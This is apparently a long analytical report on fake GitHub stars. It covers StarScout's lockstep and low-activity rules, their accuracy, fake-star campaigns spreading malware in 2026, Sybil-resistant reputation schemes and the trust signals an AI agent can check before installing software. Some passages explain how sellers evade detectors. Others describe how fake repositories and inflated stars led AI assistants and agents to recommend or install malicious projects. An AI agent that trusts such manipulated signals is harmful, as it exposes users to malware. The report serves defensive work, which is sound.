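The 99.1% figure is a weak guide to how many of the 63,872 accounts really sold stars. The records contained 23.4 million accounts, nearly all of them ordinary. The researchers ruled many out beforehand, but if ten million had remained, wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would have added 10,000 accounts that sold no stars. The classifier was also trained on the behavior of a few sellers at one time, and sellers can change how they operate. He et al. chose not to buy stars for their own study because doing so would have funded the sellers and created more spam.

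In 2023 the Dagster engineers who had bought stars from two sellers published a simpler rule for recognising throwaway accounts. StarScout uses this rule without the conditions that sellers could easily get around or that required slow, rate-limited queries to GitHub.

### Two suspicious patterns

StarScout has one rule for each of two kinds of account that sellers use. Sellers register some accounts for a single order and then abandon them, so these accounts show almost no other activity. They reuse others for many customers, which produces the lockstep pattern.

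The low-activity rule flags accounts that have starred exactly one repository and taken at most one other action, such as forking that repository on the same day. Many honest people also register, star a friend's project and never return, so StarScout counts stars from such accounts only when a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars. He et al. chose 50 because sellers often refuse smaller orders, although one of the seven sellers they list accepted orders for 20.

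The lockstep rule applies to a group of accounts and a group of repositories. It has four parameters, written n, m, ρ and Δt, and the two groups are in lockstep if they meet three conditions:

- there are at least n accounts
- there are at least m repositories
- each repository received stars from at least ρ × n of the accounts within a period of length Δt

He and colleagues set n to 50 accounts, m to 10 repositories, ρ to 0.5 and Δt to 30 days. This means at least 10 repositories must each have received at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

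In a smaller example of the rule, n is 4, m is 3, ρ is 0.5 and Δt is still 30 days, so each repository needs stars from at least two of the four accounts within 30 days. The table shows when four imaginary accounts starred three repositories.

| Account | Budget app | Photo tool | Game server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | none | 2 June |
| B | 5 March | 10 April | none |
| C | none | 12 April | 25 August |
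| D | 20 June | 15 April | 9 June |

Accounts A and B starred the budget app two days apart. B, C and D starred the photo tool within a week of each other, and A and D starred the game server within a week. All three repositories meet the condition, so the groups are in lockstep. D's star for the budget app and C's star for the game server came too late to count, but both repositories meet the condition without them.

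Under the rule, each repository has its own 30-day window, so the seller would not have avoided detection by waiting a month between customers. No single account had to star all three repositories within those windows.

Four people could easily produce such a table by chance. Coincidence is much less likely with 50 accounts and ten repositories, but the cause could still be innocent. For example, 50 students on a programming course would match the rule if they all starred the same ten assigned repositories in one month.

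### Searching for groups

A computer can't test every possible group of 50 accounts among millions. StarScout instead uses a method that Facebook adopted to find fake Likes. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe how it builds up a group from a single starting point. Applied to GitHub, the search runs roughly as follows:

1. It starts from one repository and a date, and collects accounts that starred the repository around then.
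2. It looks for other repositories that many of these accounts also starred at about the same time as one another, and adds them.
3. It shifts each repository's time window to take in as many of the accounts as possible.
4. It collects the accounts again using the new windows and repositories, dropping those that no longer match well enough.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the group stops changing or a set number of rounds is over.

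StarScout keeps the result if the group is large enough, then tries other starting points. The search is greedy: it takes the best improvement available at each step and never goes back. It can therefore miss a group that a slower search would have found, but it can handle far more data. Beutel and colleagues ran it on more than ten billion Likes. Hao He and colleagues divided GitHub's records into overlapping six-month periods so that a campaign running across the end of one period would fall inside the next.

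Beutel and colleagues apply ρ to each account, which must have liked at least that share of the group's pages on time, while He and colleagues apply it to each repository. In the small example, account C starred only one of the three repositories on time, so the Facebook version would have excluded it, leaving three accounts, too few to form a group.

The GitHub version is looser. Read literally, its definition would include an account that starred none of the repositories, if the other accounts supplied enough stars. The search presumably prevents this because it collects accounts by what they starred, but meeting the definition is still a better reason to suspect a repository than to suspect any one account.

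### How a seller could avoid the rules

Beutel and colleagues calculated how much the lockstep rule would restrict a seller who simply uses as many accounts as possible for each customer. Their example limits were 20 accounts, five pages and one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages. Every later page could get at most 19 Likes a week without the accounts forming a detectable group.

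A seller with more accounts could evade the rule more easily by mixing them. If someone with 10,000 accounts picked 50 at random for each order, two orders would have only 0.25 accounts in common on average, and no group of 50 would keep reappearing. At the $2 per account that Du and colleagues saw on the dark web, the 10,000 accounts would cost $20,000, so the rule makes evasion more expensive but not impossible. When Beutel and colleagues wrote, the maximum number of Likes a seller could deliver under the rule was an unsolved mathematical problem.

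He and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ikram and colleagues, which found that sellers of Facebook Likes could get past such detectors by imitating ordinary users and spreading the Likes out over time.

### The filter for campaigns

To avoid blaming projects that fake accounts star as camouflage, StarScout keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars and they made up more than half of that month's stars. Fake stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received. If a repository meets both conditions, He and colleagues say it has a fake star campaign, and they count the accounts that starred it in those peak months as participants.

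The fake Tallywell repository, with 200 bought stars delivered in a week, would meet both conditions. React would not, because even 10,000 camouflage stars would be less than 5% of its total.

But the filter also misses buyers who spread out their purchases. Someone who bought 40 stars a month for five months would get the same 200 stars without reaching the limit in any month. A single order of 50 stars also falls one short of the limit, so StarScout would probably have missed most of the 25 Python projects for which Shen and colleagues bought 50 stars each.

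### How accurate is StarScout?

He and colleagues tested how much of a known fake-star network StarScout could find. In July 2024 the security company Check Point described the Stargazers Ghost Network, a group of accounts that starred, forked and watched malicious repositories to make them look legitimate. The test data contained 847 repositories with more than 50 stars each, and the stars came from 15,672 highly suspicious accounts. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the accounts (76%).

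This is a good result for a method that had no access to the network's files or internet addresses. But all the test repositories had more than 50 stars, so the test doesn't measure how well StarScout works on repositories with fewer. The network also used a pool of accounts to promote hundreds of malicious pages, which is the behaviour the lockstep rule describes. Nobody has measured how many stars StarScout misses when ordinary developers trade them in chat groups.

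It is harder to measure how many of StarScout's flags are correct, because nobody has a list of which stars are real. In January 2025, He and colleagues instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub. For comparison, they also checked random samples of 10,000 repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred such repositories. The table gives the share of each group that no longer existed.

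| | Random sample | Flagged, before the filter | Flagged, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts | 4% | 19% | 57% |

Among repositories flagged by the low-activity rule, the filter raised the share that had been deleted from 14% to 79%. Without the filter, the rule apparently flags many legitimate projects that attracted newcomers.

Deletion is only indirect evidence that the stars were fake. GitHub removes repositories for malware and copyright violations, and owners delete their own, whether or not anyone bought stars. GitHub may also look for some of the same patterns as StarScout, so the two could agree because they made the same mistake.

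The comparison group also makes the contrast look starker, because a random repository with at least 50 stars is usually an established project, while 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. Comparing them with other new repositories that suddenly became popular would have been more informative.

The deletion rates therefore support the claim that StarScout finds abusive repositories, but they are much weaker evidence against the owner of a normal-looking project that is still online. He and colleagues point out that even if 99% of the flagged repositories had bought stars, about 180 would be innocent. They avoid naming any repository that isn't obviously malicious, and say that GitHub would need private evidence, such as IP addresses, before punishing anyone.

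### Six million or 3.81 million?

Before filtering, StarScout found about six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. The lockstep rule accounted for 4.93 million and the low-activity rule for 1.06 million. After filtering, 3.81 million stars remained, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories.

Many reports mistakenly combine the larger number of stars with the smaller number of repositories. For example, devtake reports six million fake stars in 18,617 repositories, which would average 322 each, but the correct average for those repositories is about 205. The mistake is understandable because the study's introduction gives the two figures side by side.

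The 3.81 million total is the safer estimate of how many stars helped suspicious repositories. The six million total also includes camouflage stars, which are fake but may have gone to honest projects, and some stars from real people who used GitHub once. Neither total includes the fake stars that StarScout missed.

Older figures still circulate. The study's first version, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), gave a lower total, which later data replaced.

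Fake stars became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, 3,499 repositories with fake star campaigns made up 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. Only about 21,000 repositories gained that many, so the figure doesn't mean that one in six of all GitHub repositories had fake stars. DevOps.com's *Fake Stars in GitHub a Growing Security Threat, Analysis Finds* gives the first version's figure of 15.84% but describes it as a share of repositories with about 50 stars, omitting that they gained the stars in one month.

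Fake stars look like a small problem as a share of all stars. He and colleagues write that the share never exceeded about 1% in any month. Their totals suggest a slightly higher figure, 3.81 million fake stars out of 326 million, or 1.2%. The share must therefore have exceeded 1% in some months, unless the monthly count left something out.

A low overall share of fake stars understates the risk to someone searching for new software. Most stars go to projects that are already famous, and fake-star campaigns are concentrated among repositories that have only just become popular.

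### What the repositories were for

Of the 18,617 repositories with campaigns, 16,834 had been deleted by the time He and colleagues checked. The public records keep a deleted repository's name but not its contents, so the researchers counted common words in the names. "Bot" appeared 1,071 times, "free" 856 times and "crack" 721 times. Other frequent words referred to Adobe programs, cryptocurrency wallets and game cheats. He and colleagues conclude that most of the deleted repositories probably contained malware disguised as pirated software, cheats or trading bots.

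That is plausible, since similarly named repositories that were still online contained malware. But the common words they list appear 7,770 times in total. Even if no name contained two of them, those words would cover less than half of the deleted repositories. For the rest, the conclusion depends on the repositories having been deleted after being active only briefly.

Of the 1,783 repositories that still existed, the researchers excluded those that had reached GitHub's Trending page or had links from published packages, then randomly sampled 299 of the rest. In that sample, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, 15% were AI projects, 13% were tools or applications, and 10% were blockchain projects. Many of the AI repositories were for academic papers or start-ups, and their owners may want stars to impress investors or employers. Fake stars are therefore a reason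 to look more closely at a project, but they don't show that its code is harmful.

Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub Trending, where developers find new projects that are gaining attention. The real number is probably higher, because the archive the researchers used covers just five programming languages. About a third of the 78 concerned AI, and a fifth were spam or phishing.

Packages in registries such as PyPI and npm linked to another 229 repositories. There were 738 of these packages, and about 70% had no other open-source package depending on them. The security company Socket, which collaborated on the study, added StarScout's results to the alerts it sends its customers. Out of two million lists of software components that its customers use, 283 triggered an alert, which suggests that companies do sometimes depend on projects with fake stars, but rarely.

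### Do real stars follow?

The earlier finding that fake stars attract a few real ones, and later repel them, comes from a regression on the repositories with fake star campaigns. He and colleagues estimated how the number of real stars a repository gained in a month depended on the real and fake stars it gained in the previous two months and on its totals before that. Their main model compares each repository with itself over time, so lasting differences in quality between projects shouldn't distort the result.

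The gain shrinks by the second month, when doubling the number of new fake stars predicts only about 2% more real ones. If a repository had accumulated twice as many fake stars by three months earlier, the model predicts about 3% fewer new real ones.

Even the small gain may come partly from fake stars that StarScout missed. The regression treats every unflagged star as real, and StarScout missed about a quarter of the accounts in the Ghost Network test. If a seller's undetected accounts added stars later than the detected ones, those stars would look like new interest from real users.

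The loss could also have more than one cause. Bought stars may put people off once they notice them, or owners who neglect their projects may be more likely to buy stars and less likely to attract users. He and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate such causes.

The result matters more to a start-up than to someone spreading malware. An attacker whose repository exists for a week doesn't need it to gain followers over several months, and the repository contributes almost nothing to a model based on monthly changes.

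### Suspicious stars on popular agent frameworks

StarScout's published results end in December 2024. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, looked at newer data for 15 popular frameworks for building AI agents. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was empty, or the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour.

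Three frameworks had more than 5% of their stars flagged:

| Framework | From new accounts | From empty profiles | In burst hours | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 27% | 56% | 2% | 27.7% |
| AutoGPT | 3% | 28% | 61% | 16.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1% | 25% | 23% | 5.9% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that these percentages don't prove that anyone faked stars, and a calculation supports their caution. For AutoGPT, 28% of stars came from accounts with empty profiles and 61% arrived in burst hours. If these two signs were unrelated, about 17% of stars would still show both, which is the share that the test flagged. The same calculation for OpenAI's toolkit gives about 6%, which also matches the flagged share.

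AutoGPT gained almost 112,000 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread on social media. Real enthusiasm on that scale produces many burst hours, and many real users never fill in their profiles, so the test can't distinguish such a surge from a large purchase of stars.

Langflow's stars are harder to explain. More than a quarter came from accounts no more than a week old, and most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. New accounts usually have empty profiles, so account age and an empty profile are nearly the same evidence, but Langflow's share of new accounts is still far higher than that of the other two frameworks.

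Zhang and colleagues suggest that Langflow may have drawn attention because IBM bought its parent company. Langflow also lets people build agents with little programming, which could attract newcomers to GitHub. A useful next step would be to check whether those accounts ever did anything else, as StarScout's low-activity rule does.

The other 12 frameworks may still have fake stars. Zhang and colleagues defend their 5% cut-off partly by citing He and colleagues' finding that 5.03% of random repositories had been deleted. That figure measures how often repositories are deleted, not how often honest stars show two of the three signs.

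### The campaigns of late 2026

Attackers have since produced fake stars much faster. On 1 December 2026 the security company JFrog described a network of 1,559 GitHub repositories advertising game cheats and bots, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). Nearly every repository had its own account, all registered in mid-November. The accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 each. That total equals about 9% of the campaign stars StarScout found in five and a half years.

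The accounts that owned the repositories also supplied the stars, so the attackers didn't need a star seller. In the latest wave, they created a repository about every 30 seconds for 11 hours. They also put up 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, an AI platform, that led visitors to the repositories. JFrog recovered one malicious program, which steals browser passwords and gaming logins from Windows computers, but didn't establish how many people had run it.

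StarScout's low-activity rule would miss these accounts, since each gave about 200 stars. Its lockstep rule is more likely to catch them, because one pool of accounts supplied all the stars within days. But He and colleagues designed StarScout to process new data once a quarter, and most repositories of this kind are gone by then. GitHub was faster in this case, having already removed an earlier wave of about 500 repositories that went up late in the week before JFrog's report.

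Some of the same network's pages may have imitated AI tools. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine repositories that appeared within about two hours on 30 November and claimed to be Windows versions of tools and models such as Langflow, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. Their owners had registered between 15 and 17 November. Each repository gained about 180 to 330 stars in less than a day. Their instructions were to paste a command into Windows or open an archive with a PIN. All of these details, including the timing, match JFrog's description. InsiderLLM did not download the files, so it describes the repositories only as likely malicious.

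Anyone looking at these pages could have noticed, without a large database, that something was wrong. None of the nine repositories had any watchers (users who ask for notifications about a project). One gained 19 forks within ten seconds from two-week-old accounts.

GitHub's lists of the accounts that have starred a repository are the obvious place to check for fake stars, but they would not load for any project that day. An agent that relied on those lists would have had to treat the stars as unverified or use other evidence.

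According to InsiderLLM's summary of a November 2026 report, Air Security found 487 public repositories containing fake agent skills that install a trojan. Five of the attackers' repositories had a combined 2,482 stars and appeared in digests of trending projects. Air Security thinks the attackers most likely bought the stars.

### Repositories with too few stars to test

StarScout can't flag many of the repositories that have reached AI agents. Investigators have published star counts for six FakeGit repositories: 90, 63, 32, 19, 10 and 5. Four of these are below StarScout's minimum of 50, including the five-star Walmart server that both Gemini and ChatGPT recommended. StarScout could flag the other two only if more than 50 of their stars were fake and had arrived in the same month.

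Six repositories are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample of the 7,600 in FakeGit, but they show that an agent can't treat the absence of a fake-star warning as a sign of safety. A low star count can even result from successful detection. He and colleagues found a phishing repository, disguised as game cheats, that GitHub had left online after removing almost all of its 149 fake stars. An agent that opened it afterwards would have seen an obscure project with nothing suspicious about its stars.

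Lowering the 50-star minimum would wrongly flag many beginners, because five stars from new accounts could easily come from the owner's classmates. A lockstep search could compensate by requiring the accounts to share more repositories, since it would be very unusual for five accounts to star the same 50 obscure projects within days of one another. Nobody appears to have published such a search for FakeGit, and it would find nothing if the attackers had used a few different accounts for each repository or had bought no stars.

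## Can any reputation score withstand fake accounts?

StarScout and similar detectors look for accounts that behave alike, so a seller can evade them by making the accounts behave differently from one another. A better defence would be a score that doesn't rise when an attacker adds accounts. Theorists have studied this problem for more than twenty years and have shown that a score cannot resist fake accounts if it treats all accounts alike. But a score computed from accounts someone already trusts can limit what the fakes achieve.

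### One person, many names

A computer on a network receives only messages sent under various names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how it could tell whether two names belong to different people. The computer can rely on an authority that gives each person one name, test each name itself, or accept new names that already accepted names vouch for. Douceur proved that without the authority, an attacker can always pass as several people except under conditions that no large network could meet.

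A network could test for fake accounts by giving every account a puzzle that takes all of an ordinary computer's power to solve. Because this test measures computing power, an attacker whose machine is 50 times as powerful as the weakest honest user's can pass as 50 users. The network must also test every account at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a different account, and there is no limit to how many accounts can pass.

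Vouching doesn't fix this, because if ten accepted names are enough to admit another, an attacker who gets ten names past the test can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get extra names accepted if honest users run their tests at different times. Among 1,000 honest users, the attacker could pass the tests of each group of ten under a different name and end up with 100 accepted names.

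GitHub issues every account on its site, so it could act as the authority. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this would require checking each person by hand or face to face, which is slow and expensive, and finding and cancelling stolen identities. The second task matters on GitHub because a check at sign-up would not stop sellers from buying or breaking into existing accounts.

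### Scores that treat every account alike

A reputation function scores each account based on the network of links between accounts. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the shape of the network, not on the accounts' names or owners. A star count is symmetric, and so is PageRank, which ranks a web page higher when highly ranked pages link to it.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that the only symmetric reputation functions that are proof against fake (Sybil) accounts are trivial ones, such as a function that gives every account the same score.

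In the proof, an attacker whose account ranks below the top one copies the whole network. The attacker creates one Sybil for every account and links the Sybils to one another in the same pattern as the originals. Swapping the two identical halves of the enlarged network would not change its structure, so a symmetric function must give the top account and its copy the same score. The attacker then controls an account tied for first place. With nine copies of the network instead of one, the attacker would control nine of the ten tied accounts.

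Nobody would copy the whole of GitHub, but a much smaller attack can be enough. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger theorem, that no symmetric function can protect its ranking even if the attacker can add only one account. Both theorems show that an attack exists for every such function, but not how much it would cost on a real network.

They also apply only to scores based on the links at a single moment. A score could use the date GitHub registered each account, and an attacker who copied the top account's links could not copy its age. The attacker could still buy an old account, though a convincing one is expensive.

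### Trust from a chosen starting point

The copying attack works because a symmetric function scores the original half of the network and its copy the same way. A user can often tell the halves apart, because they already know and trust some of the accounts in the original. Maximum flow uses this knowledge. It treats each link as a pipe with a fixed capacity and a trusted account, called the seed, as the source. An account's score is the largest amount of trust that can reach it from the seed through all the pipes together. By a standard theorem, this equals the smallest total capacity whose removal would cut the account off from the seed.

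Suppose a company's security team is the seed. It has starred projects by three developers, Ada, Ben and Chi, and each of them has starred Ines Moravec's Tallywell server. Five fake accounts own one repository each, and each account has starred and forked the other four repositories. Ben has also carelessly starred one of the five. Each star or fork counts as one point in the raw score and as a pipe with a capacity of one.

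Each fake gets four stars and four forks from the others, so its raw score is eight, while Ines has only three. But trust can reach Ines by three separate routes and the fakes only through Ben's single star, so no fake can receive more than one unit of trust, however many links the fakes make among themselves. The table shows what happens when the attacker adds 50 more accounts that behave the same way.

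| Account | Raw score | Maximum flow from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Moravec | 3 | 3 |
| Each fake in a group of 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Each fake in a group of 55 | 108 | 1 |

The fake that Ben starred has one more raw point than the table shows, but its flow is also one. A second star from Ben would not help the attacker, because only one unit of trust reaches Ben. The attacker would have to get a star from Ada, Chi or someone else the seed can reach by a separate route.

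This limit applies to each fake separately, so the fakes' scores can still add up, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. The five fakes have five units between them, and the 55 have 55. If a star count included every account with a flow of at least one, all 55 fakes could vote. To prevent this, a program can calculate the flow to all voters at once, so that the fakes share Ben's one unit and get one vote between them.

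Under maximum flow, an attacker can also rise in the ranking without gaining any trust. For example, an attacker's account might have a score of two, all of which passes on to a rival with a score of three. If the attacker deletes its links to the rival, the rival's score falls to one and the attacker ranks higher. This may be why Loiseau lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not rankings, although Stannat and colleagues say it protects both. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, as protecting both.

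Free-software developers were among the first to use such scores. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) used network flow to decide which cryptographic keys to trust. Levien later applied the idea to Advogato, a community site for free-software developers. According to MeatballWiki, members certified one another at one of three levels, and trust spread from a seed group of well-known people.

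*Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* reports that Advogato's scores worked as their designers intended, but warns that the assumptions behind such a score have to match the real site. Two people who disagreed about Advogato's resistance to attack made different assumptions about what a fooled member might do, a question that can't be settled mathematically. The blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* argues that an attacker who fools some honest members could gain trust in proportion to the square of the attack's cost. A reader replied that Levien's proof holds if the attacker can only persuade those members to trust fake accounts.

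### SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank

Maximum flow limits how much trust each fake receives. SybilGuard and SybilLimit instead limit how many fakes a network accepts, and need no central operator. In SybilGuard, an honest account and an account that wants to join each follow a random route from link to link. If the routes cross, the honest account accepts the newcomer. Routes that start among well-connected honest accounts usually cross, but a route that starts among fakes tends to stay there because few links connect fakes to honest accounts.

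The number of fakes that get in therefore depends on the number of links between honest and fake accounts, known as attack edges. Creating more fakes behind the same links doesn't help the attacker. SybilLimit made this limit much tighter, admitting roughly 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge in a network of a million users.

SybilRank is for an operator that can see the whole network, as GitHub can. The operator gives some trust to a few accounts it has checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. The process stops after a few rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. Accounts that end up with little trust relative to their number of links are the most likely to be fake.

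Prost (2026) explains in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that such methods assume honest accounts are well connected to one another and have few links to fakes. Prost cites research by Schoenebeck and colleagues in which attacks at the sparsely connected edge of the network defeated methods of this kind. Many honest newcomers to GitHub are at that edge, because a developer with one obscure project and no followers has hardly any links through which to gain trust.

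### What a link costs on GitHub

These systems were designed for friendships, which both people must agree to. On GitHub, anyone can follow a stranger, or star or fork their work, without asking. If a program treats these links as mutual, an attacker can create a thousand attack edges just by starring a thousand honest projects, which breaks the assumption that attack edges are few.

Counting only links from honest accounts to others is safer, because the attacker then needs honest people to create those links. But at the price in the exchange groups that Du and colleagues watched, 30 stars, many presumably from ordinary developers, would cost only $12. If SybilLimit performed on GitHub as it does on a friendship network of a million people, those 30 links would let in 300 to 900 fake accounts.

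Attackers can forge some contribution links as well as stars. A copied history keeps its contributors' names, so a program that trusted Orchid could have extended that trust to the malicious clones.

An accepted pull request is harder to fake, because a maintainer has to approve the change. If a score were based on accepted pull requests, trust would pass from the maintainer to the contributor, and an attacker would have to do some useful work to gain it, though agents such as Kai Gritun have made that work easier.

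### Links that cost money

A payment is a better link than a star because an attacker who pays an honest seller loses the money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rate online services that AI agents buy. Its dataset contains 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through a payment system called x402.

To rate a service that a buyer has never used, Anduin finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers and checks whether they have also paid that service. The amounts paid limit how much trust can flow along this chain. An attacker's fake buyers can pay the attacker's own service any amount, because the money comes back. But to join the chain, they must also pay honest sellers that the real buyer already uses. If they spend a total of $100 there, the attacker's score can't exceed 100, no matter how many fake buyers there are.

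Ramji and colleagues tested several ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new service. They checked how often each rating had ranked that service first, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Rating | Buyers whose next service ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
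| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow predicted choices badly because several services often tied at the maximum score. Amplified flow breaks these ties by giving more capacity to sellers that several relevant buyers have in common. It predicted choices about as well as counting those buyers did, but first place cost an attacker 23 times as much as it did under counting.

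These costs are still low for a criminal. Reaching first place for the largest buyer would cost $291, which a criminal could recover from one victim by using malware that steals passwords or cryptocurrency. The test also measured only which service buyers chose next, and a popular service may not be good or honest.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker owns no seller that the buyer already uses and no honest buyer has paid the attacker's service. Ramji and colleagues justify the second condition by arguing that such a payment would reflect real service. An attacker who ran an honest service for a year before turning malicious would break both conditions. The method would also fail if someone replaced payments with GitHub stars, because fake accounts can star honest projects for free.

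### Scoring developers

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for people and agents who want to contribute to open-source projects. The score would combine seven signals about their security record. Two concern their own behaviour, including how quickly they fix vulnerabilities and whether they add components with known flaws. The other five concern how they configure the repositories they control. Work on widely used packages would count for more, and the score would also depend on how long someone has been active and how well connected they are.

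Such a score is harder to inflate than a star count, because most of the signals require technical work. But Cheng and Friedman's theorem would apply to any part of the score that measured how well connected people are without starting from trusted accounts. The signals also measure skill at security, which a capable attacker may have. Nobody has yet tested the ARMS design on real contributors.

Kalu and colleagues illustrate this with the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The attacker opened a GitHub account in January 2021 and joined the project that October. After a long series of harmless contributions, the attacker became a co-maintainer and added a backdoor that would have let attackers take control of affected computers. It was discovered in March 2024.

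According to Kalu and colleagues, ARMS would have given the attacker a low score because the account was new, its earlier work was private, and its first public pull requests added features to a small set of projects. That describes the account in October 2021, when many honest beginners would also have scored low, so a low score would hardly have singled out the attacker. By March 2024 the attacker had more than two years of public work on an important project, which ARMS is meant to reward.

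### Vouching lists

Some maintainers have replaced scores with lists of people they trust. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026 to deal with the many worthless AI-generated pull requests that projects receive. People who already work on a project can vouch for others or denounce them, and only people with a vouch can contribute. Each project makes its own rules. The tool drew attention quickly, with 3,024 stars recorded by ecosyste.ms by 16 February, but the star count doesn't show how many projects use it.

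In terms of flow, each project is its own seed, and trust extends only a short way from it. Even a thousand fake accounts can't get in by vouching for each other, because none of them belongs to the project. An attacker has to persuade a project member, who sees the request and can refuse it.

This protection weakens when projects combine their lists, an option Rudra (2026) reports in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Combining lists saves trusted developers from introducing themselves to every project, but one careless project can then admit an attacker to all the others.

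In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer presented an index that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score. A vouch from a project with many stars counts for more. An attacker could therefore raise the scores of fake accounts by creating a repository, putting the accounts on its list and buying stars for it. The developer planned to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically, so the fake accounts could have gained permission to contribute.

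Vouch is also limited to showing whom a project's members trust to contribute. An agent choosing software needs to know whether to trust the project itself. The owner of a malicious clone can fill the clone's Vouch list with any names, including those of famous developers.

### Newcomers and patient attackers

Systems that start from existing trust put newcomers at a disadvantage. Prost cites Friedman and Resnick's finding that when new identities are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is wasteful because most of them may be honest. In Anduin, a new buyer gets no ratings, and a new service has none until a buyer connected to other buyers tries it. A good MCP server by an unknown developer would be in the same position.

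Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. But someone has to make sure nobody gets two, and that requires the central authority that Douceur found necessary. Kalu and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which ARMS would treat missing information as unknown instead of bad, and would recommend smaller changes and closer review for people with short histories. Newcomers could still contribute, but this approach takes time that many maintainers don't have.

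Making a score harder to fake can also make it less useful. Prost proposes ranking each account by its weakest signal, so an attacker has to fake every signal. In simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but the ranking also matched the quality of honest accounts less closely.

No way of counting accounts would have stopped the xz attacker, who earned trust by doing real work. Kalu and colleagues concede that a reputation system is ineffective against someone who builds trust deliberately, but reply that such attacks take considerable resources. The xz attack took more than two years. Their reply is weaker now that an agent can do much of the work, but an attacker still can't build a long history quickly. In Ramji and colleagues' data, the number of separate days on which a buyer had paid a seller predicted later choices better than the amount of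 money did. An attacker faking that record has to wait as long as an honest user, but can age hundreds of accounts at the same time.

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, instead tries to limit the damage that each malicious user can do. This approach suits a community whose members interact many times and can tolerate a few bad experiences. It offers less protection to someone installing software, because a single malicious program can do all its damage the first time it runs.

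## Which trust signals could an agent check?

An agent about to install an unfamiliar program usually has no payment records or vouching lists to consult. It can still look up facts about the project, although the agents in Shan's trials almost never did. The table compares the main signals an agent could check. The third column shows what an attacker must spend to make a malicious project pass each check.

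| Signal | What it proves | Cost of faking it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, forks and downloads | Accounts clicked a button, or programs fetched a file | A few cents per star, almost nothing per download | Good new projects have low counts |
| Age of the account and repository | GitHub registered them on a certain date | A wait, or the price of an old account | Attackers steal old accounts, and every honest project starts out new |
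| Independent projects that depend on it | Other developers chose to build on it | Nothing for packages the attacker owns, a maintainer's approval for anyone else's | Few skills or MCP servers have any |
| A link from the vendor's own site | The vendor pointed to that address | A break-in at the vendor's site | Many tools have no vendor, and an address can change hands |
| A verified registry name | The publisher controls the account or domain in the name | A free account or a cheap domain | Lookalike names pass |
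| A signed release | The holder of a key or account signed this exact file | Nothing, if attackers sign as themselves | The signer may be malicious or hacked |
| A build attestation | Which source and build system produced the file | Nothing, if attackers build from their own repository | The source may be malicious, or someone may hijack the build |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | The project follows certain security practices | A few hours of set-up | Small honest projects score badly |
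| Software bill of materials | The publisher's own list of components | Nothing | The list can leave out the malware |
| An older project with the same content | Someone else published the work first | Enough rewriting to hide the copying | Honest forks match too, and some fakes have no original |
| The contents of the download | What the user would actually run | Working software with malware hidden inside | Encrypted archives, and code that arrives later |

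### Counts, age and dependents

Star counts are easy to fake, and catalogues can distort them further. FakeGit's copy of awesome-claude-skills had 59 stars when SkillsCat, a catalogue of skills, recorded it. SkillsCat credited all 59 to each of the repository's three skills, so it showed "177 Total Stars" for the attacker's account. Its *fleurytian* page shows 284 for the developer whose work the attackers had apparently copied, because it listed only one of that developer's skills. The real repository had almost five times as many stars as the fake, but the totals made the gap look much smaller. An agent that wants a star count should at least take it from GitHub.

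A minimum repository age stops only attackers who don't wait. According to MCP Directory's *databricks-mcp-server* page, the fake Databricks repository dates from 23 February 2026. A 90-day minimum would have blocked it until late May, but it was 147 days old when Island published its report in July. The same rule would also have blocked the legitimate server that the attackers seem to have copied, which was only two weeks older. Creation dates are more useful for deciding which of two similar projects came first.

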